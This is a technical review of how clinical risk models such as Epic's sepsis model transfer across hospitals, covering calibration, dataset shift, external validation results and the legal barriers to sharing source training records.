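# Source-free test-time adaptation of clinical risk models across hospitals

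## Clinical risk models, differences between hospitals, and adaptation without the training data

A clinical risk model uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of an event such as sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), the need for a ventilator, or death. The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of measurements, diagnoses, treatments and notes. Developers train the model on past patients with known outcomes at a source hospital. When other hospitals, called target hospitals, use the model, its probabilities can be wrong because their patients, laboratories and staff habits differ. Source-free test-time adaptation methods adjust the model while it is in use at the target hospital, without source patients' records or the new patients' outcomes.

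### Inputs, outputs and alert thresholds

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairly typical risk model run by Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals. Every hour, the model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or having an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It is a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability), and its inputs include laboratory tests, vital signs, neurological status, long-term illnesses and length of stay. The developers fitted it to 649,418 hospital stays, and the patient deteriorated in about 3% of them.

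Nurses get an alert when the risk reaches 8%. At that threshold, the model catches 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The threshold is low because missing a deterioration is worse than raising a false alarm, even though a patient who just reaches 8% will probably be fine. If B is the benefit of acting on a patient who is going to have the event, and H is the harm of acting on one who is not, then acting on a patient with risk p is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, or p/(1 − p) > H/B. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the break-even risk is 10%, and clinicians accept up to nine false alarms for each true one.

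That 10% figure comes from the ovarian tumour surgery example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold for this surgery between 5% (19 false alarms per true one) and 40% (three false alarms for every two true ones). Van Calster and colleagues consider the choice a medical one, and think it misguided to search for the threshold that maximises a statistical score.

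Developers look for the alert threshold that maximises F1, a score that balances the share of events caught against the share of alerts that are right. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes an early-warning system with a fixed threshold of 72%, which was supposed to maximise F1. Only 4.4% of the time windows preceded a deterioration, and only 621 of 160,748 windows reached the threshold, so the system almost never raised an alert. A recalculation put the best threshold for F1 at 15.3%. At that threshold, the system caught 35.2% of the windows that preceded a deterioration, and 27.9% of its alerts were right. Because the new threshold was also chosen to maximise F1, it doesn't account for the harm of missing a deteriorating patient.

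Some products do not output a probability at all. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic builds into its EHR, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that a higher score means a higher risk but is not an absolute probability. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each health system. Those choices can end up far apart. At four US health systems, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. (Each system ran a version tuned on its own past patients, so some of the spread may come from the tuning.)

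### Why outcomes arrive late or never

Checking a model's predictions requires local outcomes, also called target labels, which record whether the event happened to each patient at the target hospital. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a mortality model at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicts death within two weeks, so it may take that long to check a prediction. It also counts only deaths in hospital, so a patient who dies at home the day after discharge is never recorded as a death.

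Sepsis is even harder to identify, because patient records have no reliable entry for it. Wong and colleagues identified it by a body-fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics, and a rise of two or more points on an organ-failure score, all within set time limits. Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter organ-failure score, so the two studies count slightly different groups of patients as septic. Under both rules, a patient whose doctor never ordered a culture cannot count as septic.

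Good care can also prevent the outcome that a model predicts, so a patient whom staff rescue in time may appear in the record as a false alarm. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals where nurses acted on alerts with similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the alert programme. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower in relative terms where nurses acted.

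### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

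A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 have the event (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*).

Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of deterioration for each of 100 patients, 10% for another 100, and 20% for a further 100. In these groups, 10, 20 and 40 patients deteriorate. The model ranks the groups correctly, but each predicted risk is half what it should be. Doubling every prediction would correct this without changing the AUROC, which depends only on the order. With an alert threshold of 15%, staff get no alert for the patients at 10%, even though their true risk of 20% is above the threshold.

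The 2019 paper cites a real example, a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models on two million British patients. The models had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the slightly higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model would have selected 110.

The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for none, so lower is better. For the 100 patients given a 10% risk, 20 of whom had the event, the score is (20 × 0.9² + 80 × 0.1²)/100 = 0.17. Predicting the correct risk of 20% would have lowered it only to 0.16, even though the original prediction was off by a factor of two. The score also depends on how common the event is. A model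 that gives every patient the overall event rate r scores r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and 0.09 at 10%, so a low Brier score at a hospital where events are rare may not show that the model predicts well.

The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of alerts that are right) against recall (the share of events caught) over all thresholds. Many researchers prefer it for rare events because they think the AUROC makes a model look better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues reject this in the 2024 guidance. They argue that the AUROC is meant to measure only ranking, while the AUPRC mixes ranking with the event rate and leaves out the patients whom the model correctly placed at low risk. Their objection seems right for comparisons between hospitals. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the event rate, so the same model can score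 higher at a second hospital merely because more patients there have the event.

An AUROC also depends on what counts as one case. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. When they used only the highest score from each stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for each true one. When they tested the model's predictions each hour against the following eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

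The simplest way to correct wrong probabilities is recalibration, which adjusts them with a formula and leaves the model frozen, with its weights unchanged. The standard version works on the log-odds: new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds. With a = 0.81 and b = 1, a risk of 10% becomes 20%. If b is positive, the formula keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot improve discrimination. The usual way of fitting a and b requires outcomes from local patients.

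### How hospitals differ

Hospitals differ in the patients they treat. University hospitals may treat more people with the event of interest than regional hospitals do, and differences in the recorded data account for only part of the gap. Treatments also differ. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, so a model developed before they were widely used predicts the wrong risks. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) includes this among many examples.

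Hospitals also differ in how they measure and record patients' conditions. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, and most European ones use micromoles per litre, so the same blood sample gives 1.0 in one place and 88 in the other. Newer, more sensitive assays for troponin, a marker of heart damage, detect lower concentrations, so a detectable level no longer means the same thing. Diagnosis coding changes with the edition of the coding manual and with financial incentives. Finlayson and colleagues note that documented sepsis rose after payment rules favoured it. A routine software update can also unintentionally redefine a variable.

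Hospitals also differ, less obviously, in how often they take measurements and which data are missing. Intensive-care monitors record continuously, but a blood test result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. A missing lactate value often means that nobody suspected shock, so missing values are informative, but their meaning depends on local ordering habits. At one Toronto hospital, Subasri and colleagues detected shifts when the number of tests for heart strain (BNP) and for blood clots (D-dimer) changed. They detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin assay, which suggests that it is hard to predict which differences will matter.

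### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) classifies such differences by which part of the data distribution changes. The joint distribution of a patient's recorded data x and outcome y can be factored in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a city hospital takes over rural practices and admits more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with given measurements has the same risk as before. The model performs worse after the shift if its training data included few such patients, because its estimates for them were already poor.

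In a prevalence shift, or label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. An influenza wave, for instance, brings in many more cases of the same pneumonia. The risk for given measurements also changes, and each patient's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new event odds to the old. Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a model on patients of whom 5.2% needed a ventilator, and tested it on a sample from a dataset where the rate was 15.4%. If the rate were the only difference, the odds would rise by a factor of 3.3, and a risk of 10% would become 27%. But the populations probably differ in other ways too, since a unit that ventilates three times the share of its patients may admit sicker people or ventilate earlier.

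In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes in a way that a new event rate does not explain, so patients with the same recorded data have a different true risk than before. When Covid-19 reached Michigan, fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before, and in April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model because of spurious alerts. An unnoticed change of laboratory units also changes p(y | x), but converting the units fixes it.

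Under Xiao and Snoek's strict definition of concept shift, p(x) stays fixed. This is rarely true at a new hospital, where all three shifts can occur together. According to Xiao and Snoek, most test-time adaptation methods address only covariate shift.

### What each kind of adaptation needs

The ways of adapting a model differ mainly in what the people doing it must have in hand.

| Setting | Source patients' records | Data from target patients | Local outcomes | Change to the original training |
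| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary domain adaptation | Yes | A set of patients | No | Yes, training uses both hospitals' data |
| Offline source-free adaptation | No | A whole batch, before use | No | Usually none |
| Test-time adaptation | No | Patients as they arrive | No | Usually none |
| Test-time training | No | Patients as they arrive | No | Yes, an extra task |
| Fine-tuning | No | A set of patients | Yes | None |

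Ordinary domain adaptation needs the source records, which privacy law and contracts often prevent hospitals from sharing. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on target patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. *AutoAdapt* (2026), a recent example, adapts models to a new site using a small labelled group of patients and tests them on others.

Authors define "test-time adaptation" differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) uses the term for any adaptation of a trained model to unlabelled data, including offline adaptation. Xiao and Snoek use it only for adaptation during use. The narrower sense suits hospitals better because a hospital can examine a model adapted to a previously collected batch before any patient depends on it, but cannot examine in advance every version of a model that adapts during use.

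To use test-time training, the developer must plan for it in advance by giving the network a shared first part and two outputs. One output predicts the event, and the other performs a self-supervised task, for which the patient's data supply the answer, such as filling in measurements that the program has hidden. At the target hospital, the program hides some of a new patient's measurements, adjusts the shared part until the network fills them in better, and then predicts the event. Whether this helps depends on how closely the two tasks are related.

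Source-free methods can also use a shipped summary, which is information about the source data that comes with the model in place of records. Lu and Nemati's model includes four prototypes, points that represent typical groups of source patients, and the program pulls the model's internal representation of each new patient towards them. A summary can be as small as the source hospital's event rate.

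### Four public intensive-care datasets

Experiments on health records often use four public, de-identified collections. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV covers the same hospital from 2008 onwards. The eICU database holds more than 200,000 intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals across the United States that used a remote monitoring service run by Philips. HiRID covers Bern University Hospital in Switzerland from 2008 to 2016 and includes some measurements taken as often as every two minutes.

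Training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV tests how a model transfers across years but not across hospitals, and the two datasets share some patients. Moving a model from Boston to Bern changes the country, the laboratory units and the measurement frequency at once.

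## What happened when risk models were used at new hospitals

External validation tests whether a model transfers by running it on patients from a hospital that contributed no training data. Many such studies report only discrimination, so they don't show whether the predicted risks were accurate. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful first example because hundreds of US hospitals have used it and several independent teams have tested it.

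### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The first version, which Epic released in 2018, was a logistic regression fitted to pooled records from three health organisations. Every customer received the same coefficients. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

In the first large external validation, published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan ran the model on 38,455 stays at their own medical centre. Discrimination was poor, with an AUROC of 0.63, and so was calibration. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

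Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from differences in how sepsis was defined and which scores were counted, rather than from the move to a new hospital. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a report from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), the Michigan team explains that Epic trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

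The timing of the scores alone can change the AUROC a lot. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, with the same definition of sepsis each time. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they included only scores from before a patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they included only scores from before the first sign of treatment (antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could give a high score to a patient whose doctor already suspected sepsis.

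Results elsewhere were mixed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a validation that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. It reports how the alerts performed at the threshold of 6, but not AUROC or calibration. Within a six-hour window, the alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. When the team counted sepsis at any time in the stay, even before the alert, those figures rose to 41.5% and 31.4%. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that the model did badly partly because their patients, mostly Hispanic or Black, differed from those in its training data, but they don't report alert results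 by group.

Comparing hospitals within one study is more informative, since the model and methods stay the same. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model's discrimination was worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers tentatively suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

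### The revised version, with and without local training

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train this version on their own past patients or use a "global" version without local training. A hospital without recorded sepsis outcomes can only use the global version. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, Epic supplied the architecture, inputs and training settings, and the health system trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied also tuned it locally. The three Tufts Medicine hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study ran the global version.

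Wong and colleagues compared the old and new versions of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters. Across the four hospital systems, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The new version did better at every system, but Epic had changed the algorithm and the hospitals had added local tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tuning. The team also measured calibration but reported it only as plots in a supplement.

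Local tuning did not make the four systems alike:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC, new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 38.9% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44.2% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 71.5% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60.3% | 0.92 |

The two systems with the most sepsis had the lowest AUROCs, much as in the nine-hospital study. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital.

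Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham while hiding its scores from clinicians. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole encounters it was 0.89, but among patients admitted through the emergency department it was only 0.75. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank most of them low. A hospital that tested the same model only on admitted patients would get a much worse result and might wrongly attribute it to moving the model to a new site.

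The AUROC also varied with the definition of sepsis. On the same encounters, it was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, which the hospital had used to train the model, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. Dutta and colleagues also found an expected calibration error of between 0.05 and 0.07. This is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar scores. An average error of five percentage points is large when only 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis, although Epic doesn't present the score as a probability.

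The global version seems to have ranked patients about as well at Tufts as at the three health systems that supplied its training data. Tuttle and colleagues found a stay-level AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, while Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own figures for the three systems were 0.84 to 0.88. Tuttle and colleagues did not measure calibration. Age made more difference than the change of hospital, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the youngest patients and 0.75 for those over 69.

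On hourly predictions over an eight-hour horizon, the global version's AUROC was 0.62 at Tufts, while the locally trained model's was 0.84 in Boston. The difference may not be due to local training, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, and they also defined sepsis differently. None of the three studies compared the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so none measured the benefit of local training.

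### Sepsis Watch and other models built by one hospital

Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch, a recurrent neural network (a network that processes measurements in time order), from its own 2014 and 2015 records. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. They did not report calibration.

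Summa's overall AUROC of 0.92 is good evidence that a model developed at Duke can keep its discrimination in a different state, a different type of hospital and a later period that included Covid-19. The study used an existing sepsis definition, and because it was retrospective, no Summa clinician had acted on the scores. It is harder to tell whether the model lost any discrimination, because a preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives several AUROCs for Duke: 0.882 on held-back patients, 0.943 on later patients, and 0.83 in the discussion. Summa's figure is a gain or a small loss depending on which of these is used for comparison. Several of the researchers also work at the Duke institute that developed the model, so an independent test would be useful.

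Even here, a high AUROC did not guarantee useful alerts. Valan and colleagues set a threshold at each site so that 20% of alerts would be right. The alerts then caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest emergency department and 27% at a standalone one, which had the highest AUROC of the four. Sepsis was probably rarer there, so even a small rate of false alarms outweighed the true ones. (The preprint also cites the nine-hospital Epic study as finding worse discrimination where sepsis was less common, which is the reverse of its result.)

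Other models have performed less well at new hospitals. *Machine Learning Model to Identify Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department* describes a model developed on 8,296 patients and tested on 1,744 at another institution. The AUROC was 0.86 at the first institution and lower at the second. The second institution provided a different level of care, its data came from a different period, and 29% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 21% at the first. Because these differences occurred together, the drop could not be attributed to any one of them.

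### Training in some intensive-care units and testing in others

Public intensive-care databases allow a more systematic test, because researchers can train a model on each database and try it on the others. *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction of Mortality in Elderly Patients* (2020) did this for older patients with several failing organs. It used MIMIC-III from Boston, the multi-hospital eICU database, and PLAGH-S, a dataset from a Chinese hospital that served only for testing. The AUROCs were:

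| Tested on | Trained on MIMIC-III | Trained on eICU | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
| eICU | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| PLAGH-S | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

The Boston model's AUROC falls by 0.029 when it moves to eICU, but it is only 0.012 below that of a model trained on eICU, which reaches 0.849 there. The rest of the drop suggests that eICU patients are harder to rank, whichever model is used. The eICU model's AUROC falls by 0.026 in Boston, where it is 0.043 below the local model's. Most validations compare a model's score at home with its score elsewhere, which can overstate or understate how much worse the model is than a local one.

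The same table gives some evidence on whether training on many hospitals removes the loss. At the Chinese hospital, the combined model scored barely higher than the model trained only in Boston (0.838 against 0.835), and the eICU model did worst even though its data came from many hospitals. With only one new hospital, such small differences may be due to chance. The combined model's results on MIMIC-III and eICU are weak evidence about transfer because its training included patients from both.

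The models differed more in how many patients they flagged than in how well they ranked patients by risk. At the Chinese hospital, the Boston, eICU and combined models flagged 73%, 63% and 88% of the patients who died, and correctly did not flag 82%, 86% and 69% of survivors. The combined model flagged many more patients than the other two but ranked them about as well. Differences in calibration might explain this, but the study did not measure calibration.

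*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) illustrates how much intensive-care populations differ. Its mortality models used 188,821 stays from four databases in Europe and the United States. In eICU, 5.5% of patients died in intensive care, compared with 15.8% in AUMCdb, a database from Amsterdam. Acute kidney injury ranged from 18.6% of stays in AUMCdb to 41.7% in MIMIC. Here too, the pooled training data included patients from the database used for testing, so the pooled model was never tested at a wholly new site.

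Moor and colleagues combined the predictions of sepsis models developed on different datasets, according to the preprint on Sepsis Watch. The AUROC was 0.84 on internal patients and 0.76 on external ones. Fine-tuning on a small set of patients from the target site partly closed the gap.

Developers can also train a model to ignore differences between hospitals. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained models on three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. An ordinary model's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.819, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.055. They then penalised the model during training when a second network could guess a patient's hospital from the model's internal representation. With this and a related penalty, the AUROC at the fourth hospital system was 0.842 and the calibration error was 0.039.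 The result deserves limited weight because Zhang and Li neither name the hospitals nor report how many patients they included. They also did not train a model at the fourth system to show what was achievable there.

Models in this literature commonly performed worse at new hospitals. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) reports that mortality models did worse on external hospitals' data, by varying amounts, with or without normalisation specific to each hospital. Such normalisation needs no outcome data, so its failure to remove the loss is discouraging for simple adjustments. Vent.io, which predicts the need for a ventilator, also lost performance between San Diego and MIMIC-IV. Frozen models lost performance too in the experiments on InputAdapter, an adaptation method.

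However, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt found no performance gap when they split a public sepsis dataset by hospital for TableShift, their 2023 benchmark for models that use tabular data. A change of hospital is evidently not enough by itself to make a model worse. But public datasets usually put all records into the same variables and units, which removes some of the differences a model would meet in use. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for intensive-care sepsis, found that fewer than half of the studies reported external validation. Much of the evidence also comes from the same few sources. According to the review, repeated use of MIMIC and eICU may make the studies' results less independent.

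### When staff act on the alerts

Once a hospital switches alerts on, they affect the outcomes used to judge the model. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Both orders are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the patient becomes more likely to count as septic and the alert is more likely to be scored as correct. Successful treatment makes the patient less likely to count as septic, so the alert is more likely to be scored as false.

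Alerts were live in the Houston study and at all four of Wong and colleagues' health systems. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed near its historical level after the new version was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. This makes a large distortion from the alerts less likely, although errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the total. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the model without showing clinicians its alerts.

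The effect also complicates later updates. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that alerts may lead staff to treat patients who never develop sepsis, and that any retraining must allow for this. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on recent outcomes may be training it partly on outcomes that earlier alerts influenced.

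### Which shifts the studies could identify

Differences in prevalence are the easiest to see because they show up in the event rates, but they cannot explain the variation in AUROC by themselves. A pure prevalence shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients with the event have the same characteristics as before, and so do the patients without it. Wong and colleagues tested the first Epic model at four health systems with the same coefficients and the same sepsis definition. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so something besides the event rate must have differed.

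Covariate shift is a plausible explanation, and it can lower the AUROC even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 1% risk and half have a 20% risk. A model that predicts exactly those risks has an AUROC of about 0.75. At a second hospital, where half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk, a model that predicts the exact risks has an AUROC of only about 0.60, because the patients' risks are closer together. The lower figures for intensive care, for older patients and for hospitals with many cancer patients fit this pattern. None of the studies shows that covariate shift is the whole explanation, since sicker patients may also have a different risk from other patients with the same recorded data.

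To detect a concept shift, researchers would have to compare the observed risk of patients with the same recorded data at different hospitals, which a single AUROC cannot do. The MIMIC-III and eICU results come closest to showing a concept shift, because a local model outperformed an imported model on the same patients. But the imported model may have been trained on too few patients of some kinds to estimate their risk well. A change in the definition of sepsis also looks like a concept shift, because the same patient can count as septic under one definition but not another.

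Wong and colleagues traced one problem to a difference in how hospitals work. On Epic's advice, the revised model's scores do not count in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they obtain one. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis encounters met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. Wong and colleagues excluded these encounters from the analysis, so Michigan's AUROC, already the lowest of the four, does not reflect them.

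## Why the training records stay at the first hospital

The most direct way to identify a shift would be to compare individual patient records from the source and target hospitals. Target hospitals can rarely do this, because they usually receive the model without the source records. Privacy law forbids some transfers, but contracts, approvals and costs prevent many that the law would allow. Researchers tend to blame the law. For example, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *An adaptive federated learning framework for clinical risk prediction* that privacy regulations usually make it infeasible to transfer data between institutions, although their own experiment used records from seven US hospitals, all taken from one shared database.

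### US law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits how US hospitals, insurers and their contractors disclose health records. A hospital can disclose identifiable records for a purpose such as adapting a risk model if each patient signs an authorisation. Collecting signatures from several hundred thousand past patients is infeasible, but an ethics or privacy board can waive the requirement for research.

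A hospital can also de-identify the records, after which HIPAA no longer applies to them. Under the Safe Harbor method, it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most addresses. Under the alternative, Expert Determination, an expert certifies that the risk of re-identification is very small. Most risk models need the time since admission rather than the calendar date, so a target hospital could still use the de-identified records to adapt a model.

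HIPAA also lets hospitals share a limited data set, which keeps dates and postcodes but drops names, record numbers and other direct identifiers. The recipient must sign a data use agreement, and the purpose must be research, public health or health-care operations, which include quality improvement. Adapting a purchased model would probably qualify. HIPAA alone therefore rarely stops one US hospital from sending usable records to another.

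Sending records abroad can also break a US Justice Department rule. Since April 2025, the rule has barred organisations from selling or licensing bulk health data, meaning data on more than 10,000 Americans, to buyers linked to six "countries of concern", including China and Russia. De-identifying the data makes no difference. In one of the rule's examples, licensing a chatbot to such a buyer can count as giving access to the health data used to train it, because the chatbot can reproduce that data. A US hospital can still send records to a European one under the rule, but a commercial contract must forbid resale to the listed countries.

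### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, the patient's own care, or scientific research with legal safeguards. The hospital also needs one of the ordinary legal bases for processing personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, notes both requirements in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

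The GDPR exempts only anonymous data, from which nobody could identify the patient by any means they are reasonably likely to use. It has no list of identifiers to delete, so an extract that satisfies Safe Harbor in the US may still be personal data in Europe. If a hospital replaces names with codes, the data are pseudonymised, and they remain personal data for anyone who can link the codes back to patients. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to make that link.

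Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states' governments did not adopt that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so hospitals can't yet count on a change in the law.

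The European Health Data Space regulation will make it easier to reuse health records. It took effect in March 2025, but most of its chapter on secondary use doesn't apply until 26 March 2029, or until 26 March 2031 for some categories of data (European Union, 2025). The 2029 date covers health-record data, and the 2031 date covers genomic data. Secondary use means any use other than a patient's own care. It includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, according to *European Health Data Space (EHDS)*, an unofficial guide.

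Even then, the source hospital's records will not move to the target hospital. According to the European Commission's *What is the EHDS Regulation about*, users will need a permit from a national health data access body and will have to work in a secure processing environment, from which they can't download personal data. They will get pseudonymised records only if anonymised ones are not enough for the purpose, and patients will be able to opt out. A target hospital could use such an environment to compare the two groups of patients before it starts using a model, but it could not keep the source records alongside the model while it runs. Whether the hospital could take out a model it had adapted in the environment would depend on whether the model contained personal data.

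### Contracts, ethics approvals and vendor secrecy

A contract can forbid uses of patient records that the law allows. PhysioNet, a repository run from MIT, distributes the MIMIC, eICU and HiRID datasets. Researchers who sign its agreement for credentialed data promise not to share access with anyone else and to use the data only for scientific research. These duties continue after the agreement ends. A hospital therefore couldn't keep MIMIC records with a model used in routine care, even though the records are de-identified.

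The ban on sharing also covers online services. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) tells researchers not to send records to third parties through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Researchers who use a cloud service must verify that it does not keep the data, train on them or let people review them.

Ethics approvals usually cover a named team and project. The Regenstrief Institute (2025), which supplies health records for research in Indiana, releases data only to the study team that the ethics board approved, and only after the necessary agreements and approvals are in place. It does not waive its fees. A target hospital could apply for its own approval and pay for its own extract, but this is slow and expensive. For a vendor with hundreds of customers, repeating the process for each one may be impractical.

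Vendors also have commercial reasons not to share training data, and often have no right to share it. Some withhold the model as well. *Adapt the Data, Not the Model* (Gotfrid, Aran and colleagues, 2026) describes closed scoring services that return predictions but give no access to the weights.

### Records that hospitals could share but don't

Sometimes no rule forbids the transfer, but the records are hard to supply. A hospital that adopts Sepsis Watch now would need Duke's extract from 2014 and 2015, along with the definition of every variable at the time. Many protocols require researchers to destroy an extract when the project ends, and a source hospital that has since changed its EHR software may be unable to recreate it. Staff at the source hospital would also have to find the variables, convert the units and answer questions, and the hospital gains nothing from this work.

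Some research networks are designed to leave records at the hospitals that hold them. In OHDSI, an international network, researchers send the same analysis program to each participating hospital and get back only summary results. The US drug-safety system Sentinel and the European network EHDEN work in much the same way. Hospitals in N3C, the US Covid-19 collaborative that Gotfrid and colleagues list with these networks, instead send their records to a central enclave, where researchers analyse them without downloading them.

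The public intensive-care datasets show that hospitals can share records when someone arranges the privacy review, ethics review and access controls. An independent privacy expert certified that eICU met the Safe Harbor standard, as Pan and colleagues report, and MIT's ethics board waived the requirement for patient consent. To obtain MIMIC, researchers complete a training course, apply for credentials and sign the data use agreement, according to the MIMIC website.

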